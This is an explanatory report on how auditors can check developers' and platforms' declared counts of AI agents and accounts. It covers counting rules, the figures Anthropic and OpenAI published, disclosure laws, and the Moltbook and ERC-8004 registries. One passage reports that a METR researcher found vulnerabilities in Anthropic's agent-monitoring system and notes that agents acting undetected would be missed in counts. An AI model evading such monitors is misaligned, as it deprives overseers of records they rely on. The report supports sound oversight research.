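# Verifying how many AI agents and compute accounts a developer has

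## What does a reported number of AI agents or accounts count?

An AI agent is software, built around an AI model, that takes its own actions to pursue tasks. It might search the web, write and run code, send messages or make payments, with only occasional human supervision. Companies that build, host or use agents often state how many they have, and cloud and model providers can also state how many accounts their customers use to buy computing. Such a figure is a declared total, and whoever states it is the reporter. An auditor (a regulator, a contracted examiner, a treaty partner or an outside researcher) may want to know whether the figure is true.

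An auditor usually cannot find out whether a reported number of agents is right, partly because the company reporting it holds the records. The auditor first needs to know what the number counts, because people mean such different things by "an agent" that two honest companies with identical systems could publish totals a hundred times apart. Futurism's *Oops* reports that DaVita's chief information officer told The Wall Street Journal that employees of the kidney-care company have created over 10,000 agents. The same article cites an estimate by the consulting firm Gartner that the average Fortune 500 company uses fewer than 15. The gap seems likelier to come from different counting rules than from DaVita being far ahead of everybody else. DaVita's figure probably includes any agent an employee has set up, and Gartner's only those a company has formally put to work, but the article doesn't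 say how either was counted.

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as an AI agent. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) call existing definitions "nebulous" and, instead of choosing one, require a system to have four properties: it works with little oversight; it breaks a high-level goal into steps (in practice, it makes at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions); it can change things in its environment; and it copes with new and loosely worded tasks. The 30 agents in the index are products, so Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, is one entry however many people run it.

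### Models, instances, agents, accounts and principals

A model is a trained network, stored as a large file of numbers that its owner can copy onto as many machines as the owner can afford. An instance is one running copy or session of a model. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines an instance more narrowly, by its context window (the text available to the model) and the user who opened it. Under this definition, a continuous chat is one instance and regenerating a reply creates a new one, so a user who presses "try again" five times adds five instances to the count.

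The number of agents can be higher or lower than the number of instances, because an agent may use one instance at a given moment, many, or none. An agent can exist without a running instance if its state is stored. In *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), a benchmark for agents that keep an identity over time, each test agent had a private directory of stored files and took part in 32 separate conversations, each of which began fresh and reloaded those files at start-up. The stored state lasted from one conversation to the next, so between conversations an agent of this kind can be just a folder on a disk. A company will include that folder if it counts the agents it has set up, but not if it counts only those running. Since an idle agent takes almost no resources to keep, a total that includes idle agents can grow very large even if they do no work.

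Sub-agents cause the opposite problem. Anthropic describes a research system in which a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 splits a question into parts and hands them to sub-agents running Claude Sonnet 4. This system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on the company's internal evaluation, so developers have a practical reason to build this way. The user asks one question and gets one answer, and whether to count one agent or several is a matter of convention. The four criteria of Staufer and colleagues would not fully settle the question. A sub-agent that only reads web pages and reports back would fail them because it changes nothing in its environment, while one that writes and runs code might pass.

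A reported total can vary greatly depending on what counts as an agent. In *Anthropic's Boris Cherny, creator of Claude Code*, Goldman (2026) quotes Cherny as having "maybe a few hundred" agents one morning and thousands or tens of thousands on other days. Cherny also said that Claude Code now has "subagents that are other Claudes". His larger figures presumably include these subagents, though he did not explain how he counted.

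A compute account is a customer record at a cloud or model provider, through which the customer uses and pays for computing or model access. A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent or account acts. Counting accounts or principals does not give the number of agents. Chan and colleagues note that user accounts only separate the activity of one user's AI systems from another's, and that the access tokens programs present to online services identify a user or a device. Ten thousand agents can use one account, and a company can hold a separate account for every department. A count of deployed systems also does not show how much they are used. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey of people who build agents, 35 respondents gave the number of end users. Of their deployments, 42.9% served hundreds, and 25.7% served between tens of thousands and over a million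 a day.

Other units are possible. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents on blockchains, models an agent as a unique identifier together with the cryptographic keys it controls, its declared capabilities, a reference to its underlying model and a level of autonomy. Identifiers are easy to count exactly, but the count is not very informative, because two entries with different identifiers may share a model, capabilities and the person behind them. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, counts by role. If one model on one cluster of chips provides conversation for a hundred "virtual friends", he counts a hundred, since that is what the users meet. He also considers adding up the computation done, which avoids the question of where one individual stops and the next begins. The total is not a count of individuals, though, and converting it into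 one takes further assumptions.

### Thin and thick identity

The fullest treatment of the problem is *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), by two law academics and a philosopher. It opens with a scenario set in 2030. A householder accepts a Claude agent's offer to speed up the home internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself. Some measure the network, and others consult a service that runs on another company's GPT model. A cluster of small open-source Qwen agents probes the router, and the household's Alexa coordinates with the rest. Three months later the FBI comes to the house because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access points. By then the Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the Claude agent that approved one of the routings.

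The Claudes might count as one agent, since they began as identical copies, or as 18, the original and its seventeen copies, since each had its own task and memory. The Qwen agents might count separately or as parts of the systems that used them. Arbel and colleagues deliberately leave open how many agents took part, then split the question into two problems.

Thin identity ties each action of an AI system to a human principal. It has been compared with the know-your-customer rules that require banks to establish who is behind a transaction. If all seventeen copies of an agent trace back to one householder, the count of principals is one, and adding copies would not change it. The hard part is tracing actions to a principal, especially when an agent of unknown origin has joined in.

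Thick identity distinguishes AI agents from one another as lasting units with stable, coherent goals. Arbel and colleagues want it because they expect many harms that no human principal could have foreseen or prevented at reasonable cost, and they think the law should penalize the agent in those cases. A penalty deters an agent only if it frustrates that agent's goals. They illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty, of whom Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, and the law should treat them as two agents. If each is content as long as either of them gets what she wants, punishing one achieves nothing, and the law should treat them as a single agent. The correct count therefore depends on the twins' goals rather than the number of bodies.

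AI agents have no bodies to use as a starting point for counting. A developer can replace an agent's model, instructions and memory piece by piece, and no agreed rule fixes when the old agent has ended. A copy may take only the model's weights, the weights and instructions, or the entire history up to that point. Some agents last for minutes. An observer has to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, but two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals. Arbel and colleagues accept that the thick problem is unsolved. Their remedy is a registry of AI-run corporations with human owners on record. Not everybody agrees that the problem needs solving. They quote the legal scholar Jack Balkin, for whom the key question is how to allocate rights and duties among human beings.

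You can check a number without settling much of this dispute. Counting the people and organisations behind a set of agents or accounts requires thin identity. Thick identity is necessary only when the total is supposed to count independent actors, for instance because each will carry its own liability or cast its own vote. No one, including whoever reports it, could verify such a total with present methods. Most reported totals require neither kind of identity, only a unit fixed by convention, a unique identifier for each unit, and some assurance that no unit has been counted twice.

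### One deployment, five totals

In an invented example, a platform hosts customer-service agents for 40 businesses. Thirty-nine are small and have registered 100 agents each, for a total of 3,900. The fortieth, a retail chain, used a script to register 8,100 agents from a single template in case it needed them. The platform's list therefore holds 12,000 entries.

In September, the small businesses gave work to 2,400 of their agents, and the chain gave work to 600 of its own. At noon on 30 September, 180 agents were working on a task. The chain's agents all share one configuration, meaning the same model, instructions, tools and permissions. The small businesses use 149 configurations between them.

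| Counting rule | Total | What an auditor must be able to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 12,000 | One entry from another |
| Active this month | 3,000 | Which entry carried out each September task |
| Running now | 180 | Which sessions belong to which agent at noon |
| Distinct configurations | 150 | One set-up from another |
| Distinct principals | 40 | Which business stands behind each entry |

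All five totals are correct, though the largest is 300 times the smallest. Only the last total depends on thin identity, and none depends on thick identity.

The table also leaves out some choices about what to count. Some of the 180 agents at work at noon had started sub-agents, 420 in all, so someone who counts every running copy would report 600. Two entries with the same configuration but different stored memories count as one configuration but, on most views, two agents. If some businesses opened a separate account for each department, the 40 principals might hold 65 compute accounts, which differs from all five totals in the table.

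### Stock, flow, peak and average

Some of these figures are stocks, or quantities at a point in time, such as the 12,000 entries on the list or the 180 agents at work at noon. Others are flows, or quantities per period, such as the tasks that agents began in September. "Active this month" mixes the two, since it covers a period but counts each agent once however often it worked. Published figures come in all these forms. The software company FICO told The Wall Street Journal, according to Futurism, that its 3,500 employees create dozens of new agents every day, which is a flow. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. That figure also measures activity over a period, but it counts sessions rather than agents, so comparing it with the number of agents running at noon would make no sense.

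The length of a run connects the two. In any system that is roughly steady, the average number of runs in progress equals the rate at which runs start multiplied by their average length, a result that queueing theory knows as Little's law:

L = λ × W

Suppose the invented platform's agents began 90,000 tasks in September, or 125 an hour. If a task lasts 72 minutes (1.2 hours) on average, about 150 agents should be at work at a typical moment. A report with the same number of tasks and the same average length, but an average of 1,500 agents at work, would have at least one of the three figures wrong.

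A stock can therefore rise without any increase in the number of tasks. Anthropic found that among the longest-running Claude Code sessions the time worked before stopping went from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. If every run had lengthened in that proportion, the number in progress at once would have gone up by about 80% with no extra starts. (These are the extreme sessions, so the average may have moved much less.)

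Peak and average counts can differ just as much. The platform could average 150 agents but reach 1,400 on the day of a big sale, and it could then truthfully advertise "up to 1,400 agents at once". Cherny, who heads Claude Code, likewise reports tens of thousands of agents on some days. *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*, a study of Claude Code usage data by jellyfishresearch, found that ordinary users mostly run one or two agents at a time. Multiplying the number of Claude Code users by the number of agents Cherny runs would therefore give a total that is far too high.

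### What a claim must contain before anyone can check it

An auditor can test a reported number of agents only if the reporter states the unit, the time, the boundary of the system covered, how copies and sub-agents are counted, and which records support the figure. For the invented platform, a sufficient statement might be: "At noon UTC on 30 September, 180 registered agents had a task in progress on the platform's own servers. This figure excludes anything customers run on their own machines. Sub-agents, of which there were 420, count as part of the agent that started them. The task log and the computing bills for that hour support both numbers." The statement could still be false, but an auditor could check it against those records.

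News reports can leave out what a published figure covers. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed how many agents do research and engineering work inside the company. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* both give about 30,000 at any one time in August on one internal platform, which Mint describes as the company's most-used. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives over 30,000 "at the company", without the limit to one platform. Agents on other internal platforms would be included in Ghaffary's figure but not in the one Mint and CNA give.

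Even in the fuller version, the press accounts leave unclear whether sub-agents count and whether "at any one time" means an average or something like a usual minimum. The figure also gives little indication of how many runs start each day. With 30,000 agents running at once, an average run of 45 minutes would imply 960,000 starts a day, while an average run of ten hours would imply 72,000.

### Who gains from a wrong number

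A declared total can exceed the true number because it includes duplicates, empty registrations or invented entries (inflation), or fall below it because agents or accounts were omitted or relabelled (understatement). Those reporting the total can have reasons to do either, but some of these reasons are better supported by evidence than others.

Publicity is the best-documented reason to report a large number of agents. *Counting agents is the wrong scoreboard* (Kimber, 2026) urges business leaders to ask about outcomes instead, which implies that some already judge by agent counts. Executives at FICO and DaVita volunteered their companies' figures to a newspaper. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that advertises its membership total, drew wide attention in early 2026. Staufer and colleagues warn that estimates of what agents do and what they are worth are prone to hype and conflicts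 of interest. This evidence shows that a large number is useful for publicity, but not that any of these companies stated a false one. A loose enough counting rule would let them report a large number truthfully.

The Business Times' *The AI boom is threatened by an epidemic of unreliable numbers* reports that technology shares fell in October 2026 after one newspaper put OpenAI's revenue near $50 billion. Another outlet had reported $70 billion a week earlier. Investors might also react to uncertainty about the number of agents, but this is an argument by analogy, since the episode concerned only revenue.

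A third motive for inflating the count would arise wherever a system allots influence per agent. Xia and colleagues survey designs in which agents vote on the rules of a blockchain or earn rewards for taking part in it. If each identifier had one vote, a single party could gain power by entering many Sybil identities, which appear separate but are all under its control. For AI agents this danger remains mostly hypothetical, since Xia and colleagues find that research on agents in blockchain governance is still confined to isolated studies.

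The strongest reason to expect developers to understate their number of agents is liability. Arbel and colleagues argue that everyone who makes or uses AI systems runs some legal risk, and so will prefer, other things being equal, that the systems' actions be hard to trace back to them. This inference from incentives seems sound, but it isn't based on observing anyone hide agents. Public scrutiny could also encourage understatement. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic published its figures in a week when several heads of AI companies were calling for slower development, and a company in that position might well wish its number were smaller. But Anthropic volunteered the figure, and nothing in the reports suggests that the company lowered it.

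Cost is a more everyday reason to leave agents out of a count. In the article that Futurism relays, an executive at Magnum Ice Cream expects employees to build many copies of the same agents and worries about the bill for running them. The company therefore plans to condense and centralise them, and an employee who wanted to keep a favourite agent might have a reason not to list it. A vendor that charged by the agent, or a law or treaty that capped the number of agents, would create a similar motive. These last motives are hypothetical, and they would depend on the counting rule as much as on honesty. Under a cap on agents running at once, the invented platform would report 180 and leave out its 420 sub-agents if the rule allowed it, while still advertising 12,000 in its sales brochure.

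## What do developers report now, and who checks it?

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each voluntarily published figures about their own use of agents, in units that are hard to compare. Anthropic reported that roughly 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on one internal platform. OpenAI reported the ratio of agents' working time to human working time, but no total.

Besides the doubt about sub-agents, The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* leaves unclear whether an agent counts while it waits for a person to reply or an experiment to finish.

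Anthropic disclosed a second figure that allows a rough test of the first. According to Mint, the company's monitoring system analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. If 30,000 agents ran throughout the month, they worked about 22 million agent-hours, so each made about 45 decisions an hour, or one every 80 seconds, which is a believable pace for software that reads files, edits code and runs tests. With only 3,000 agents, each would have made a decision every eight seconds, which is also possible. The test could therefore catch a hundredfold error, but probably not a fivefold one. Both figures also come from Anthropic, and the billion decisions may include those made by agents on other platforms.

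Anthropic told the press that every action its agents take passes through a monitor before it happens. If the company keeps a record of these actions and each entry identifies the agent, it could presumably produce a log that someone outside the company could use to count the agents.

Some newspapers omit even the phrase "at any one time". In Paraguay, ABC Color's *Claude ya hace por sí solo una cuarta parte del trabajo* (2026) reports that Anthropic "has" some 30,000 agents for research and engineering, which a reader would probably take to mean a fixed workforce.

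The headlines mostly reported a different number, the 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads". Anthropic got this figure by examining internal work records, including Slack messages, and grading the work on an automation scale developed by the research group Epoch AI. One agent working for a month could produce the same share as a thousand working for an hour, so the 26% can't be used to check the 30,000 figure.

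### OpenAI's agent-workdays

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent labour for every workday of human labour, counting a workday as eight hours. Before June, the agents had run for less total time than the humans worked.

An outsider can convert this ratio into an average number of agents per researcher. For each eight-hour day that a researcher works, agents run for 3.1 × 8 = 24.8 hours, about the same as one agent running round the clock. If OpenAI's total includes weekends, the average falls to about 0.74 (3.1 × 40 hours, divided by the 168 hours in a week). A thousand researchers would therefore have between 740 and 1,030 agents running on average. However, OpenAI's page doesn't give the number of researchers, and it uses "researcher" for anyone in the research organisation, including people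 who manage projects or build infrastructure.

Anthropic's figure of 30,000 agents running all day and night equals 90,000 eight-hour workdays every 24 hours. At OpenAI's ratio, Anthropic would need at least 29,000 people in research and engineering, which is almost certainly many times the number it has. Anthropic may use agents far more heavily than OpenAI does, and its count may also include sub-agents or waiting agents that OpenAI's running time leaves out. Different counting rules probably explain a good part of the gap, but the published figures don't show how much.

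OpenAI comes closest to counting agents when it tracks how many of its researchers run four or more at once. It says this measure uses each researcher's daily peak and includes sub-agents as well as agents the researcher started directly. A researcher whose one agent briefly launched three sub-agents would therefore qualify. OpenAI doesn't say whether the 3.1 ratio also includes sub-agents.

OpenAI also reports that the median researcher uses over $600 of computing a day to run models, at the prices outside customers pay, and that the researcher at the 90th percentile uses over $7,000. An auditor could compare these sums with usage records, but the sums don't show whether the money went on one expensive agent or fifty cheap ones. OpenAI calls its measurement efforts preliminary and says its metrics cover most but not all use of coding agents, so any total based on them would be too low by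 an unknown amount.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, misreported the 3.1 workdays of effort as more than three days of "research output". The figure measures running time, which is an input to the research rather than its output. OpenAI reports that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* correctly describes the ratio as showing how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

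### Have outsiders checked any of this?

Neither OpenAI's page nor the press accounts of Anthropic's figures mention an outside check. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has seen related information. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to unpublished information that included how the companies used those models. But METR did this work between March and June, before the September figures came out, to assess catastrophic risk. Receiving usage data from a company is also a weaker check than testing the data against the company's logs.

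In one case, an outsider closely examined a developer's self-report on usage. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied partly on a survey about how its models were used. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, the wording and coarseness of its questions, and earlier METR research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. METR objected to what Anthropic inferred from the answers and did not accuse the company of inventing any.

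Anthropic's internal monitoring of agents would be the obvious source for a count, and METR has also tested part of it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat that part and found several new vulnerabilities. If agents can act undetected, a count drawn from the monitoring records will miss them.

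Ghaffary reports that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to its own employees' access. An evaluator with this access could probably check the 30,000 figure directly. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were involved in one incident, which shows that an outsider with access to logs can count agents.

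Until such access becomes routine, the public mostly has to rely on what companies choose to release. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

### Agents sold to the public

The AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, shows how much an outsider can learn without special access. It covers 30 products chosen from 95 candidates: 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating business tasks. Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 pieces of information about each product from documentation, websites, demonstrations and published papers, but did not run experiments on the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and 23% responded in some form, but only four of the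 30 sent substantive comments.

The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries. Gaps were most common on safety, evaluation and social impact, where 135 of 240 entries were empty. The researchers marked confirmed absences separately, so an empty entry doesn't mean that a developer has nothing to report.

The index is even less useful for finding out how many agents are running. To select products with a large impact, Staufer and colleagues accepted 10,000 web searches, 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer's participation in certain industry bodies and safety commitments. None of these criteria measures how much a product is used. Search volume mostly reflects public interest, and the researchers acknowledge that people may not search by name for an agent built into a larger product. The types of information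 they describe include release dates, prices, tools and approval requirements, but not the number of users or running agents. They also excluded products that companies use only internally, so the index would not have covered a system like Anthropic's internal platform.

Customers and websites can't easily fill the gap. Twelve of the 30 products give users no way to monitor their usage, or only notify them when they reach a limit. Seven publish stable identifiers and network addresses that let websites recognise their agents, while six present themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, so that a website can confirm where they came from. Even then, the website can count the requests but not necessarily the agents, because one agent may send hundreds.

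### What researchers want developers to disclose

Two groups of researchers have listed in detail what developers should disclose about the AI they use internally, and neither group made the number of agents a priority.

Charnock and colleagues focus on models that do "privileged" work inside a developer, such as AI research or maintaining the systems that train new models, whether or not the public can also use them. They want developers to disclose what these models do, how long they run without human steering, what share of the computing for internal model use they account for, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change.

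Charnock and colleagues considered asking for the total number of internal deployments active at any one time and how long each had been deployed, but decided these mattered less than the tasks, the degree of autonomy and the monitoring. The number of deployments might also differ from the number of agents. A company that makes one model available to all its staff could call that a single deployment, even if it led to 30,000 agents.

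The other list comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) organise a developer's report around the dangers of AI systems misbehaving on their own initiative and employees misusing them. Their summary of key indicators includes uses, permissions and monitoring, but not the number of agents or instances. The "counts by tier" listed under access controls are presumably the number of people with each level of access. They also suggest that developers can generally limit reporting to their most capable or riskiest internal model. A count limited in this way would omit every agent running on an older or cheaper model.

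Other proposals are broader. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recommends targeted transparency about who can use internal systems, how they use them and who oversees them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics that include capital's share of research spending, which would track automation without requiring a definition of an agent.

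Putting the number of agents low on the list is reasonable for judging how dangerous a deployment is, since one agent that can rewrite training code probably deserves more attention than a thousand that summarise documents. But oversight is hard to judge without knowing how much there is to oversee. Mint reports that a second Anthropic system, which reviews activity afterwards, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of the most serious cases go to humans. Whether 50 is enough depends partly on how many agents were running and how much they did.

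Charnock and colleagues concede that disclosure has costs:

- Details of how a company divides its computing could reveal its research strategy, and could push competitors to speed up.
- Descriptions of tasks could give away proprietary methods or new uses, and admitting to a lot of autonomy could attract criticism or regulatory scrutiny.
- Information about safeguards could help someone get around them.
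- Pressure to publish could discourage a company from examining its own practices too closely.

They propose publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties in confidence. They accept that a regulator might still dislike what it reads. They don't estimate how much staff time reporting would take, but expect most of the work to come at the start, when a developer has to inventory its internal models. Delaney and colleagues likewise want information about insider threats to go in a confidential annex, because malicious employees could use it as a guide.

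Reporting a count of agents seems easy by comparison for a developer that already logs everything its agents do. Competitors could still learn from the count, since a jump from 30,000 to 60,000 would suggest a big expansion of automated research, but Anthropic evidently considered that risk acceptable.

### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union have rules that bear on a developer's internal use of AI. Delaney et al. and Charnock et al. review these rules, and none of the provisions they describe requires a count of agents.

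| Law | Status | What it requires on internal use | Access to records |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | In force since January 2026 | A published plan for managing catastrophic risk, and regular summaries of risk assessments for the state | No direct requirement for outside evaluation |
| New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Substantially the same, with the summaries confidential | Quarterly summaries go to the state |
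| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice for general-purpose models | Duties on these models since August 2025; Commission enforcement powers since August 2026 | Assessment of systemic risk; developers that sign the code also describe how they use the model | The European Commission can request information to assess compliance |

The New York date comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

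The two state laws give developers a lot of discretion. A company must describe how it manages the risk from internal use and then follow its plan, but Delaney and colleagues point out that the laws set no minimum standard for the plan. The summaries are due every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule". A developer could apparently comply for years without stating how many agents it runs. Charnock and colleagues note that SB 53 doesn't directly mandate third-party evaluation, so an outside auditor would probably need the company's consent to see the logs. California also requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. Such a report might include the number of agents involved, but it would not give the company's total.

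Charnock and colleagues admit that a developer could understate its risks if nobody outside can check. They think the incentive to mislead is weak, though, because SB 53 creates a written record that regulators can use if the developer's claims turn out to be false. This argument is weaker for claims about agent counts than for claims about model capabilities. If a developer understates what a model can do, outsiders may find out when they test the released version. Outsiders have much less evidence of how many agents ran on an internal platform in a given month, so a false total could stay in the record unnoticed.

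The EU's rules give a regulator a better chance of obtaining the logs. Under the Code of Practice, a developer must describe how it has used a model, including in developing other models. It could do this without giving any numbers, but Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask for further information it needs to assess compliance. But the code applies only to companies that sign it, and Delaney and colleagues note that the Act doesn't explicitly say whether its duties cover internal use. A developer asked for its agent logs could therefore argue that the Commission had no right to them.

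## What did checks of two public agent registries find?

Anyone can examine a public registry, an open list that gives each agent a unique identifier, without the permission needed to see a developer's internal logs. Researchers have studied Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, and ERC-8004, a technical standard for listing agents on blockchains (public records that many computers keep jointly). In both registries, fewer than one in ten entries had even basic evidence of a working agent.

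### Moltbook: 1.5 million agents, 17,000 owners

Moltbook, a discussion site similar to Reddit, opened in late January 2026. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that over 150,000 agents registered in the first 72 hours, and within days the site claimed 1.5 million.

According to *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, Moltbook's database listed about 17,000 human owners at the end of January, or one for every 88 agents. Wiz also found that the site did not limit how fast anyone could register agents, so one person with a simple script could have added millions. The site had no way to check whether an AI model or a person was behind an entry.

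The average of 88 agents per owner may not describe a typical owner. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) explains that registering an agent took a single request to the site, without a login, and that a human then verified the agent through email and a post on X. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the link to a human as optional. The 1.5 million could therefore include many agents that nobody claimed. If owners had claimed only 100,000 agents, for example, they would have averaged about six each, and the other 1.4 million would have had no recorded owner. Wiz doesn't report how many agents had a recorded owner, so its figures can't show how many a typical owner ran.

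Li found a similar number of owners in public data. Li collected posts and comments by 55,932 agents from the site's first two weeks and identified 18,651 X accounts that owned agents. If these accounts own those 55,932 agents, the average falls from 88 agents per owner to three, and most of the mass-registered agents never posted. But Li doesn't say which agents the 18,651 accounts own. Li also warns that errors may remain in the paper, which took less than three weeks and relied heavily on AI tools.

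Of the owner accounts, 30.9% had no followers and another 20.5% had fewer than ten. A further 6.7% had a handle of five letters and eight digits, a pattern typical of automated sign-ups. An account without followers may belong to someone who hardly uses X or who opened it just to claim an agent. Since one person can open many X accounts, even if every agent had its own handle, that wouldn't show that every agent had its own human. There can also be fewer handles than people, because a team may share one.

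Agents' names provide some evidence of mass registration. Li found that 31% of 22,020 early agents belonged to groups of three or more whose names differed only by a number or an ending such as "bot". The largest group had 167 members, all called some version of "coalition_node", and 167 strangers are very unlikely to have chosen that name independently. Other groups may be coincidences, such as the 125 agents with the base name "Gpt", which could easily have had 125 different owners.

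### How many agents ever posted?

An agent can be registered without ever doing anything, so several researchers have downloaded Moltbook's public content and counted the agents that posted or commented. They include Li, Zerhoudi and colleagues, and Ayan (2026) in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) also did this in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, following the site for over eight months.

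| Study | Data up to (2026) | Posts collected | Agents that posted or commented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 10 February | 226,938 | 55,932 |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 9 March | 1,312,238 | 120,852 |
| Ayan | 29 March | 2,194,643 | 175,036 |
| De Marzo and colleagues | 6 October | 4,189,979 | 184,909 |

The later studies found more agents partly because more had joined and partly because the studies captured more of the site. In Ayan's data, over 86,000 agents had written a post by the thirteenth day, half of all the agents that ever did. Li found far fewer over a slightly longer period. Li's data also contains 174,282 comments with no author's name, which can't be used to count agents.

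Deletions can also make a count too low. Chen and colleagues downloaded posts on 9 February and again on 16 February, and 57,093 posts from the first download were missing from the second. Most were spam. If the site deleted everything an agent had written, a researcher who collected posts later would see no sign that the agent had been active.

Even so, the two largest studies agree well. De Marzo and colleagues found 9,873 more agents than Ayan, and their data runs for another 191 days, or about 52 new agents a day. They separately report that the number of newly active agents had fallen to a few tens per day. Since the two studies collected their data independently, a total of about 185,000 is probably close. That total excludes agents that only read or voted, which none of these studies could count.

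De Marzo and colleagues put this at about 12% of registered agents, but they divide a count from eight months of activity by the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed in its first days. Chen and colleagues report that the site's own total passed 2.8 million within three weeks. Dividing by that total gives 6.6%, and the share would be lower if registrations continued to grow.

The registered total has also misled researchers. Chen and colleagues write in their introduction that over 2.8 million agents share discoveries and debate best practices on Moltbook, but their data for the first eleven days, the busiest period they studied, contains posts by 32,644 agents.

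A single post in February is also weak evidence that an agent is still active. De Marzo and colleagues found that the number of agents posting or commenting in a week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and had fallen by more than a factor of ten, to below about 12,400, by October. Zerhoudi and colleagues report an even steeper fall. Of the 53,809 agents with at least five posts or comments, 92.7% had been silent for over two days when their data ended on 9 March, leaving 3,918. The weekly figures are a better guide, because the two-day test would wrongly treat an agent that posts every weekend as having stopped.

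### Were the active accounts AI agents?

Most of the agents that posted on Moltbook never wrote a sentence. Ayan found that 62.8% of posts were short pieces of code or similar entries for creating and claiming digital tokens. The most common type followed MBC-20, a scheme that outside developers had brought to the site. A separate program read these posts and credited tokens to the agents that posted them.

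Of the 172,738 agents that wrote posts, 109,959 (63.7%) posted only token transactions. Another 56,417 posted only ordinary language, and 6,362 posted both, so 62,779 agents wrote at least one post in ordinary language. Token transactions also explain much of the early growth. On 9 February, 73,750 agents posted for the first time, and 96% of that day's posts were token transactions.

A simple script can write a token post without an AI model, and anyone who wanted more tokens had a reason to run more accounts. Many of the 109,959 token-only accounts may therefore not have been AI agents. Ayan couldn't test this, but notes that the site didn't verify whether its agents were genuine.

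Li tried to separate agents acting on their own from those with a human prompting them, using the timing of their posts. Many Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that wakes an agent on a schedule to check the site. Li reasoned that an agent left to its schedule should post at regular intervals and that human prompting should make the intervals irregular. To measure this, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average length:

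CoV = standard deviation of gaps / average gap

An agent that posts exactly every four hours has a coefficient of variation of zero. Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and values above 1 as a sign of human influence. Only 9,838 agents had the five posts needed for the calculation. Of these, 15.3% fell in the autonomous range, 54.8% in the human-influenced range, and the rest in between.

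These percentages shouldn't be used to estimate how many Moltbook agents were autonomous. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active agents still posting or commenting near the end of their study were irregular too. These agents often acted several times within a minute and then went quiet, which looks like a script working through a batch rather than a person typing. (They counted comments as well as posts, while Li counted only posts.)

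Li's main validation is also weak. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours from 31 January, and owners had to reconnect their agents afterward. Li reports that 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, and takes this to mean that human-operated agents returned first. Elsewhere in the paper, Li contradicts this by attributing a burst of regular posting in the days after the restart to scheduled agents coming back before the humans.

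Heavy activity doesn't show that accounts are independent either. In Li's early data, four accounts wrote 32.4% of all comments. When more than one of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li thinks one person probably controlled all four, although their comments were more varied than usual, which could point to several operators.

### ERC-8004: 173,473 entries on three blockchains

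ERC-8004 launched on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026 to help agents from different organisations find one another and decide whom to trust. Registering an agent creates a uniquely numbered entry that belongs to a wallet (a blockchain account). The owner can attach the address of a registration file, but this is optional. The file describes the agent and lists its services, which are the online locations where others can reach it.

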